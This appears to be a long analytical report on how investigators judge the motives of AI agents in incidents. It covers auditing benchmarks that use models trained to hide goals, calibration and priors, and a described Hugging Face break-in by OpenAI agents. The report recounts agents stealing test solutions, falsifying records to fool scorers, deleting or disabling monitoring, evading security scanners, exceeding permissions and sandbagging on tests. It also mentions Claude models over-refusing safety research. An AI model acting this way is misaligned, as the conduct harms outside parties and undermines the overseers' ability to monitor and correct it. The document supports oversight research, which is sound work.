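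Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters its users, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes tests without solving the problem. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

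The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and in most configurations had one extra tool. It wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs of each of the 13 tool configurations on every model, or about 11,600 runs in total. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
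| Chat only | 35.5% |
| A tool that makes the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| A tool that makes the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| A tool that forces the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
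| Steering, which alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Several tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, the investigator sometimes hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without help, the investigator never tried it. Second, some tools distracted it. Honesty steering often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these leads. Third, it sometimes saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. The Petri summaries of one model described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, which was the hidden behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

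A developer therefore has to test a tool by comparing investigators who have it with investigators who don't, because a tool may not improve an investigation even if its output contains the answer.

AuditBench measures how often an investigator finds a behaviour, but not whether the investigator is calibrated. An investigator scores the same whether it lists the correct behaviour as its tenth guess or is sure of it. Researchers could fix this by asking for a probability with each guess and computing the Brier score. AuditBench's task also differs from an incident investigation, in which the investigator starts from a known act and tries to work out why the agent did it.

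*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test much closer to that. Researchers would prepare two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and one by mistake, and an investigator would have to write a report that incriminates only the first. In the essay's rough attempt at this, one model had to repay a friend but also had a secret instruction to send money to an address that differed from the friend's by a single letter. The other model only had to repay the friend. The researchers then replaced the friend's address with the other address throughout the second model's transcript, so that both transcripts showed a payment to the same address. A few dozen such pairs would produce a table like the one with five cases above.

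### Predicting what an edit will do

Researchers can also score an explanation without planting a behaviour in the model, by checking how well the explanation predicts what the model does when someone edits the prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CHIVE, for thousands of behaviours that models show without special training. Most of the team work at Anthropic.

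CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for something odd in them. It then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses after each, and counts how often the oddity recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a short function that produces random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

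Another AI then gets the original transcript and a description of one edit, and states the probability that the edit changed the behaviour substantially. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less, and they exclude the cases in between.

They used this to test three tools that read a model's activations: a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool Anthropic used on Mythos 5; an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into labelled features. The table gives the results for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen effective edit than to a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

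| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the odd behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only three of the 479 cases where the edit was effective.

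These scores measure discrimination alone. A predictor that halved all its probabilities would get the same score, although its calibration would change completely.

The result bears on claims about what a model believed, such as those Anthropic drew from the Mythos 5 transcript. In a summary of the study for Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise, and that is a prediction about the effect of an edit. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence" until somebody tests them.

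A commentary in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, accepts that the result counts against the tools but points out that the test favours other methods, because every behaviour in it has a cause that someone can edit. The tools may do better where no realistic edit exists, for instance when a model avoids serious harm because it silently suspects a test, but nobody can easily check the tools in those cases either.

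Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved greatly, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well. The researchers therefore found no sign that a model has inside knowledge of what causes its behaviour, which is another reason to treat its explanations as testimony. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data about a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

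Investigators can use the method to build their own record. Before each rerun with a changed prompt, they write down the probability that the behaviour will become, say, 30 points less common. After 50 reruns, they have 50 scored judgements about the agent they are investigating. Good scores would show that they understand what drives the agent in the situations they tried, but they could still be wrong about its motive if a rival explanation predicts the same results.

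Sheshadri and colleagues think the hardest part of an investigation is coming up with the right hypothesis, but Karvonen and colleagues think it is choosing between hypotheses. Karvonen's group took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In each case, the models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. The two groups probably disagree because the investigator in AuditBench isn't told what to look for, whereas these models were given a description of the behaviour. People investigating an incident usually have a description too, so choosing between hypotheses is likely to be their main difficulty.

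### Do the results carry over to real incidents?

Planted behaviours may be unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 specially trained models with those of the originals while both read unrelated web text. The differences in the first few tokens often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained to love cats, these differences pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty". An AI investigator with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

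Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of these traces, although it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. The traces also help explain why tools that did well in auditing games failed in CHIVE. A planted behaviour can show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas a natural one is usually caused by something in the prompt that looks ordinary, such as the name "max".

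It is also unclear whether any planted behaviour resembles a goal a model picks up in ordinary training. In AuditBench, the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find after some kinds of training than after others. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group is closer to future frontier models. A developer deciding whether an investigator would catch a model that hides its goal well should therefore give more weight to the hardest group than to the average.

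An investigator who is well calibrated on short cases might be badly overconfident on a long one, for example by treating many copies of the same message as independent evidence. CHIVE mostly studies single responses of up to 500 tokens from models that write no reasoning first, while the Hugging Face transcripts were far longer and less reliable. Nobody has published a calibration record for long incidents.

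These objections mostly suggest that investigators will do worse in real investigations than in the tests. There is therefore little reason to trust an investigator on real behaviours if they do badly on planted ones, and a good score is only modest evidence that they can be trusted.

### Choosing a prior

An investigator who is perfectly calibrated on practice cases can still be overconfident about real incidents if deliberate evasion is more common in the practice cases. Suppose an investigator trains on a set in which half the agents meant to evade their monitors, and is perfectly calibrated on it. When this investigator says 90 per cent, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. The table shows what probability the same evidence would justify if deliberate evasion were rarer in real incidents.

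| Share of cases that are deliberate | Probability after the same evidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |

If 5 per cent of real cases were deliberate, an investigator who judged them the same way as the practice set would be wrong about two-thirds of the time when "90 per cent" sure that a case was deliberate. The right prior depends on how often alarming behaviour has a malign cause, which nobody knows.

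*If we had a misalignment warning shot* contains the best-known collection of cases, a list of ten. In one, UK AISI found that some Claude models were unusually likely to refuse certain safety research tasks, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI. Anthropic investigated similar cases and concluded that the model may have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it. In another, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one particular tool, but broke that instruction after the tool stopped working properly. The violations stopped once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

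The essay's list contains cases chosen because they were benign, so it can't serve as a base rate. Someone could easily find ten examples if 90 per cent of alarming behaviours were benign, but could also expect to find ten among 50 investigated cases if only 20 per cent were. The list is about equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It does show that benign explanations are common enough to justify a serious search for them, and it suggests what they tend to look like.

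Some of the ten explanations are also only partly benign. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks, but Anthropic later counted similar recklessness in its models' real intrusions as misalignment. The Gemini models that recognised a test and misbehaved on purpose are another doubtful case. Three of the ten come from Anthropic's investigations of its own models, and Anthropic has an interest in what those investigations find.

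A list of this year's intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents would give a different impression, since it would contain many acts that the agents knew were out of bounds. It would be no better as a base rate, because those intrusions became known through the harm they did.

To estimate a base rate, a developer would have to decide which cases to count before knowing how they turn out. It could draw 60 alerts at random from all those its monitoring system raised over three months, and investigate them equally thoroughly. Suppose 45 prove to be mistakes, 6 are misalignment and 9 remain unresolved. The share of misalignment in the sample is then between 10 and 25 per cent, depending on how many of the unresolved cases are misalignment. Leaving those 9 out would be risky, since an agent that hides its motives well is especially likely to be among them. The figure would apply only to that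 developer's models and monitor, and might be out of date after the next release.

Until somebody does this, an investigator has to choose a prior by judgement. It should favour mistakes and misread instructions over a hidden plan to escape control, because people have documented many such errors and few clear cases of such a plan. But the prior for a hidden plan shouldn't be so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it. Someone who starts at one in 1,000 needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 9,000 to reach 90 per cent, and few investigations will produce that much independent evidence.

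A single prior for "malign" motives is also too crude. After the Hugging Face attack, an investigator has good reason to expect that an agent caught tampering with a test wanted to pass it, which is a bad motive but a common one. A wish to gather power for later use should get a much lower prior. When the result depends on the prior, as it does in the table above, investigators should report results for several priors.

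## Writing the judgement about an agent's objective

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation on 8 August. On 26 August Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This changed the reason for the break-in, but not the fact that it had happened. The early accounts had put the act and the reason in one sentence, as if both were equally certain.

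### Five claims in one finding

A finding about an agent's objective can contain up to five claims. The table lists them separately for the coding agent that deleted a monitoring module, as an investigator who suspects the worst might state them.

| Claim | What the investigator suspects | Best rival explanation | What could change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | It deleted the module and the line recording the deletion | A crash removed the line | A backup of the change record |
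| What it knew | It knew the company wanted the module kept | It took the module for dead code | A note in its earlier reasoning about what the module was for |
| Its immediate aim | To stop its commands reaching the monitoring team | To make each command run faster | Reruns in which the module is fast |
| Its further aim | To do something the team would have stopped | To avoid alerts that interrupted its work | A record of what it did while unmonitored |
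| Whether it would act alike elsewhere | It would disable monitoring in other jobs | Only the wording of this job led to the deletion | Reruns with other jobs and other wording |

The evidence for these claims usually gets weaker further down the list. A log records actions more or less directly, but an investigator has to infer what the agent knew and wanted. Most steps have only a few plausible immediate aims, but each of those aims could serve many further ones. The last claim is about situations that the log doesn't contain.

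The uncertainty also adds up. Suppose an investigator gives the five claims probabilities of 99, 93, 90, 75 and 60 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. (These numbers are invented.) The probability that all five are true is

0.99 × 0.93 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.60 ≈ 0.37

A sentence that asserts all five is therefore probably wrong somewhere, even though each part of it is more likely than not.

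Reruns can make an investigator surer of how a model tends to behave than of what it believed in the original incident, which reverses the usual order. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic therefore knows quite a lot about how Mythos 5 behaves in that kind of exercise, but what the model believed during the real attack remains in dispute. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, partly because whenever the newer models did harm, they had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

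Each claim needs its own probability and confidence level because each rests on different evidence. A complete server record can justify high confidence about what an agent did without showing why the agent did it. Each claim also needs to be weighed against its own strongest alternative explanation, since ruling out a crash does not rule out a misunderstanding. Saying in advance what would change the judgement, as Heuer's method requires, makes it harder to explain away inconvenient evidence later.

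### How published reports word their findings

Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the scorer worked. "Primarily" usefully allows for other motives. "Seemed" signals doubt without indicating how much, a fault Sherman Kent found in "appears".

The investigators are much more explicit about their limits. They list what they could not check, and they say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. But that statement covers everything from the number of agents involved to their motives, so a reader has to work out which findings it weakens most. They also often write that they "cannot rule out" something, which could mean a chance of 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

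They are more precise about concealment, because they separate the audiences an agent might have wanted to deceive. The AI analysts reported that agents very frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, for example by disguising a password so that a scanner would not reject a file. The analysts rarely found reasoning about evading people, and what they found was weak. The strongest examples of this were aimed at Hugging Face and other targets of the hacking, such as a malicious change labelled "isolated diagnostics".

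Press coverage soon dropped that distinction. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported that the agents had taken steps to hide their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. The article it was summarising, by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, described hiding cheating from the automated scorer. Investigators can make this kind of error less likely by stating who or what the agent was hiding something from each time they report it.

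In its summary table, Anthropic rates three models' behaviour from red (more concerning) to green (less concerning). Mythos 5 has two red cells, for ignoring strong evidence that its environment was real and for disregarding whether that mattered. Opus 4.7 has a green cell for accepting that its target was real, and yellow ones for showing too little concern about the effects and for not checking its authorisation.

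The table usefully separates what each model recognised from what it did about it. The colours show how worrying each finding is, which Anthropic calls a subjective assessment, but not how likely it is to be true. In one orange cell, interpretability evidence "weakly suggests" a gap between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state. A reader can't tell whether orange means a very serious problem with weak evidence or a moderate problem with better evidence. A second column for confidence would distinguish the two.

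METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines two separate scales for comparing incidents. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. An agent that openly breaks into a server would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness, while one that quietly invents a test result might score low on overreach and high on deceptiveness.

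These scales let investigators compare incidents without settling what further aim the agent had, but they still depend on judgements about its mind. Overreach counts only what an agent did knowingly, so a low score could mean that it did little or that it misunderstood its limits. Deceptiveness includes choosing a method because it lowers the risk of getting caught, so the scorer has to judge why the agent chose it. Neither scale records how sure the scorer was.

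ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine work, and that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Admitting this is better than choosing an explanation too early, but an investigator who can't settle on one can still list the candidates and give each a probability. Without those probabilities, readers don't know whether OpenAI puts the chance of deliberate evasion at 2 per cent or 40 per cent, and those figures would justify very different precautions.

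### A model judgement on the Hugging Face attack

The judgement below uses the American probability terms, with their ranges beside them. The author chose the probabilities and confidence levels as an illustration, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators gave any.

> OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and copied private data. Several hundred agents almost certainly took part (95–99%, high confidence). The best rival explanation is that the AI analysts counted many agents that only discussed the attack, and checking 50 randomly chosen participants by hand could change our judgement. Most of these agents very likely knew the attack was outside their task (80–95%, moderate confidence). The best rival explanation is that many never considered the question, and checking what each agent wrote before it joined could change our judgement. Most of their steps inside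 Hugging Face were almost certainly attempts to get data, or access to more data (95–99%, high confidence). The best rival explanation is that they wanted the machines for computing power or internet access, and evidence that many agents ran unrelated work there would change our judgement. It is likely that the most common main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, so that agents could pass their tests (55–80%, moderate confidence). The best rival explanation is that more of them mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' runs, which is unlikely (20–45%), though labels from people who read a random sample of the transcripts could reverse this order. Agents running the same models would likely attack outsiders again if they had impossible tests, internet access and contact with one another (55–80%, low confidence). The best rival explanation is that the attack depended on agents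 happening to find leaked credentials, and reruns in a copy of the environment could change our judgement. These models might also attack outsiders during ordinary work, but we have too little evidence to estimate the odds.

High and moderate confidence have the meanings given in the annex to the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary.

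The break-in needs no probability because Hugging Face's records, OpenAI's records and the transcripts all show it, and "almost certain" would suggest a doubt that nobody has. The number of agents does need one, because the figure of about 700 comes from an AI analyst's search. Even if that search wrongly included a third of those agents, more than 460 would remain, so it is safe to write "several hundred" but not "700".

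The claim about what the agents knew gets a lower probability. Their written reasoning supports it, but the AI analysts checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, all from the early set that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. Agents also gave one another assignments, which some may have taken for instructions. These gaps rule out high confidence, although the claim is only about most of the agents and could still be true with quite a few exceptions.

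The agents' immediate aim is more certain than what they knew, because their actions show it more directly. They extracted files, posted credentials on the message board, and downloaded datasets and source code. Their written reasoning is consistent with that aim, and the agent that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines did not do so.

For the further aim, the author gives probabilities of 70 per cent to the scorer, 22 per cent to solutions or other agents' records, and 8 per cent to anything else. The scorer also led clearly in the matrix of rival explanations. The author doesn't go as high as 90 per cent because the main count of motives covers only 100 agents from one hour, and nobody checked the AI analyst's labels in detail.

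The 8 per cent includes gathering access for later use. METR knew of no agent outside an artificial scenario that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, which supports a low figure. But its study covered agents in early 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

The scorer and the solutions both matter to an agent that wants to pass a test, so these figures also support the broader claim that the most common aim was related to passing the test, with a probability of 70 + 22 = 92 per cent, or "very likely". A reader who wants to know whether the agents were collecting power needs this broader claim, while someone redesigning the test needs the narrower one because hiding the answers and hiding the scorer are different tasks.

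The last judgement is above even odds because the agents had done similar things more than once. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store, and in July they broke into an outside customer's test environment before attacking Hugging Face. But these episodes mostly come from the same kind of test, so they are not independent evidence about other settings. OpenAI also says that after the incident it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the internal model behind most of the attack, so that model is unavailable.

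### Who chooses the questions

The evidence about what the agents would do elsewhere is limited partly because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to cover that question. On 29 July they settled on seven questions. METR had published a proposal for such investigations shortly before, which The Decoder summarises. The table compares the seven questions with METR's proposal.

| Question | METR's proposal | Agreement with OpenAI |
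|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | Yes | Yes |
| What prompts and instructions did the agents have? | Yes | Yes |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Yes | Yes |
| How did their reasoning change during the incident? | Yes | Yes |
| Did they actively deceive people or conceal what they did? | Yes | Yes |
| Did copies of a model work together? | Yes | Yes |
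| Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour? | Not separately | Yes, at OpenAI's request |
| Which safeguards were active? | Yes | Their effectiveness was excluded |
| Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern? | Yes | No |
| Would the agents have done worse things in other circumstances? | Yes | No |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Yes | No |
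| Would the planned countermeasures address the root causes? | Yes | No |

The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier message boards and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

The investigators could report that many of the test's tasks were impossible and that this drove agents to cheat. They could not investigate whether OpenAI's training had made the agents willing to attack a company when a task was impossible. Both explanations may be true, but a reader who sees detailed evidence for one and none for the other will probably blame the test too much. Investigators with a restricted scope should therefore state, next to any finding about cause, which possible causes they did not examine.

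Access matters as much as scope. METR proposed that independent researchers should be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It suggested that a deeper investigation could remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but had no access to the main model or its training data.

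METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. This should help METR judge whether the models behave the same way elsewhere. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation against it.

### Who may edit the report

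OpenAI could redact any non-public information from what Wijk and colleagues published. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, had already included a similar statement.

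Such a statement is valuable because it would embarrass METR if it turned out to be false. But it only covers what a company removed, and a reader also needs to know which questions the company ruled out from the start.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim, and they paraphrased others. They marked each paraphrase with curly braces and put angle brackets around parts whose meaning they were unsure of. Marking paraphrases this way is good practice, but a paraphrase already contains an interpretation, which can obscure an agent's motive. An agent that wrote "harmless test" and one that wrote "looks harmless" may have had quite different intentions, and a paraphrase could easily make them sound the same.

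When a report has limited room for quotations, investigators should quote verbatim the passages that their judgement of the agent's motive most depends on. They should also quote the strongest passage against that judgement. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the quotations agree because the evidence as a whole does or because someone selected only those that agree.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used free computing credits and hopes for access to future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them fuller data, which exposed the gaps in its first selection. The arrangement worked reasonably well, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout.

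### Calls for an investigator with legal powers

Fortune argued that no independent institution would have discovered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, confirmed what happened or required the companies to disclose them. A few weeks later, outside researchers working without a company's help found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The researchers could rebuild the deleted pages because the wiki had kept its edit history. They would have had no comparable record of an incident inside a company's own systems.

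MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety organisations asked the Trump administration in July to open an independent investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena want a permanent federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents and can demand documents and testimony. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. In the passages Common Dreams quotes, Arnold and Llerena also propose limits to protect developers. An investigation would start only after a clear trigger and cover only that incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

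Powers like these would help most with claims for which voluntary investigations provide the weakest evidence. For an AI agent, the evidence includes the model itself. An investigator who could order a company to preserve the model and provide secure access to it could test how it behaves in other circumstances, which Wijk and colleagues could not do. However, if the investigator's powers were limited to the incident, lawyers might interpret that limit as excluding such tests. Legal powers would also do little to settle what an agent believed when the records and reruns fit two explanations equally well.

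One objection is that companies may volunteer less information once an agency can compel them to disclose it. Companies would still have reasons to cooperate, such as correcting a misleading public account. But engineers may write fewer candid notes if they expect investigators to read them, so an agency would need rules that protect honest reporting.

### What the law requires companies to report

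California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include the incident's cause or the model's objective. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

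An agent's aim can still affect whether a company has to report an incident. Loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and it must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool a scorer they thought was checking them. Whether that counts as subverting the developer's monitoring depends partly on whom the agents meant to deceive.

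The European Union asks for more detail about causes. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, these reports include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors that contributed to them, and any failure of safeguards.

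The code doesn't require companies to state what the model was trying to achieve. A company could describe the deleted monitoring module, quote the instruction about old logging code and explain why no filter blocked the deletion. That might satisfy the root-cause analysis requirement even if the company never said whether the agent deleted the module to escape monitoring.
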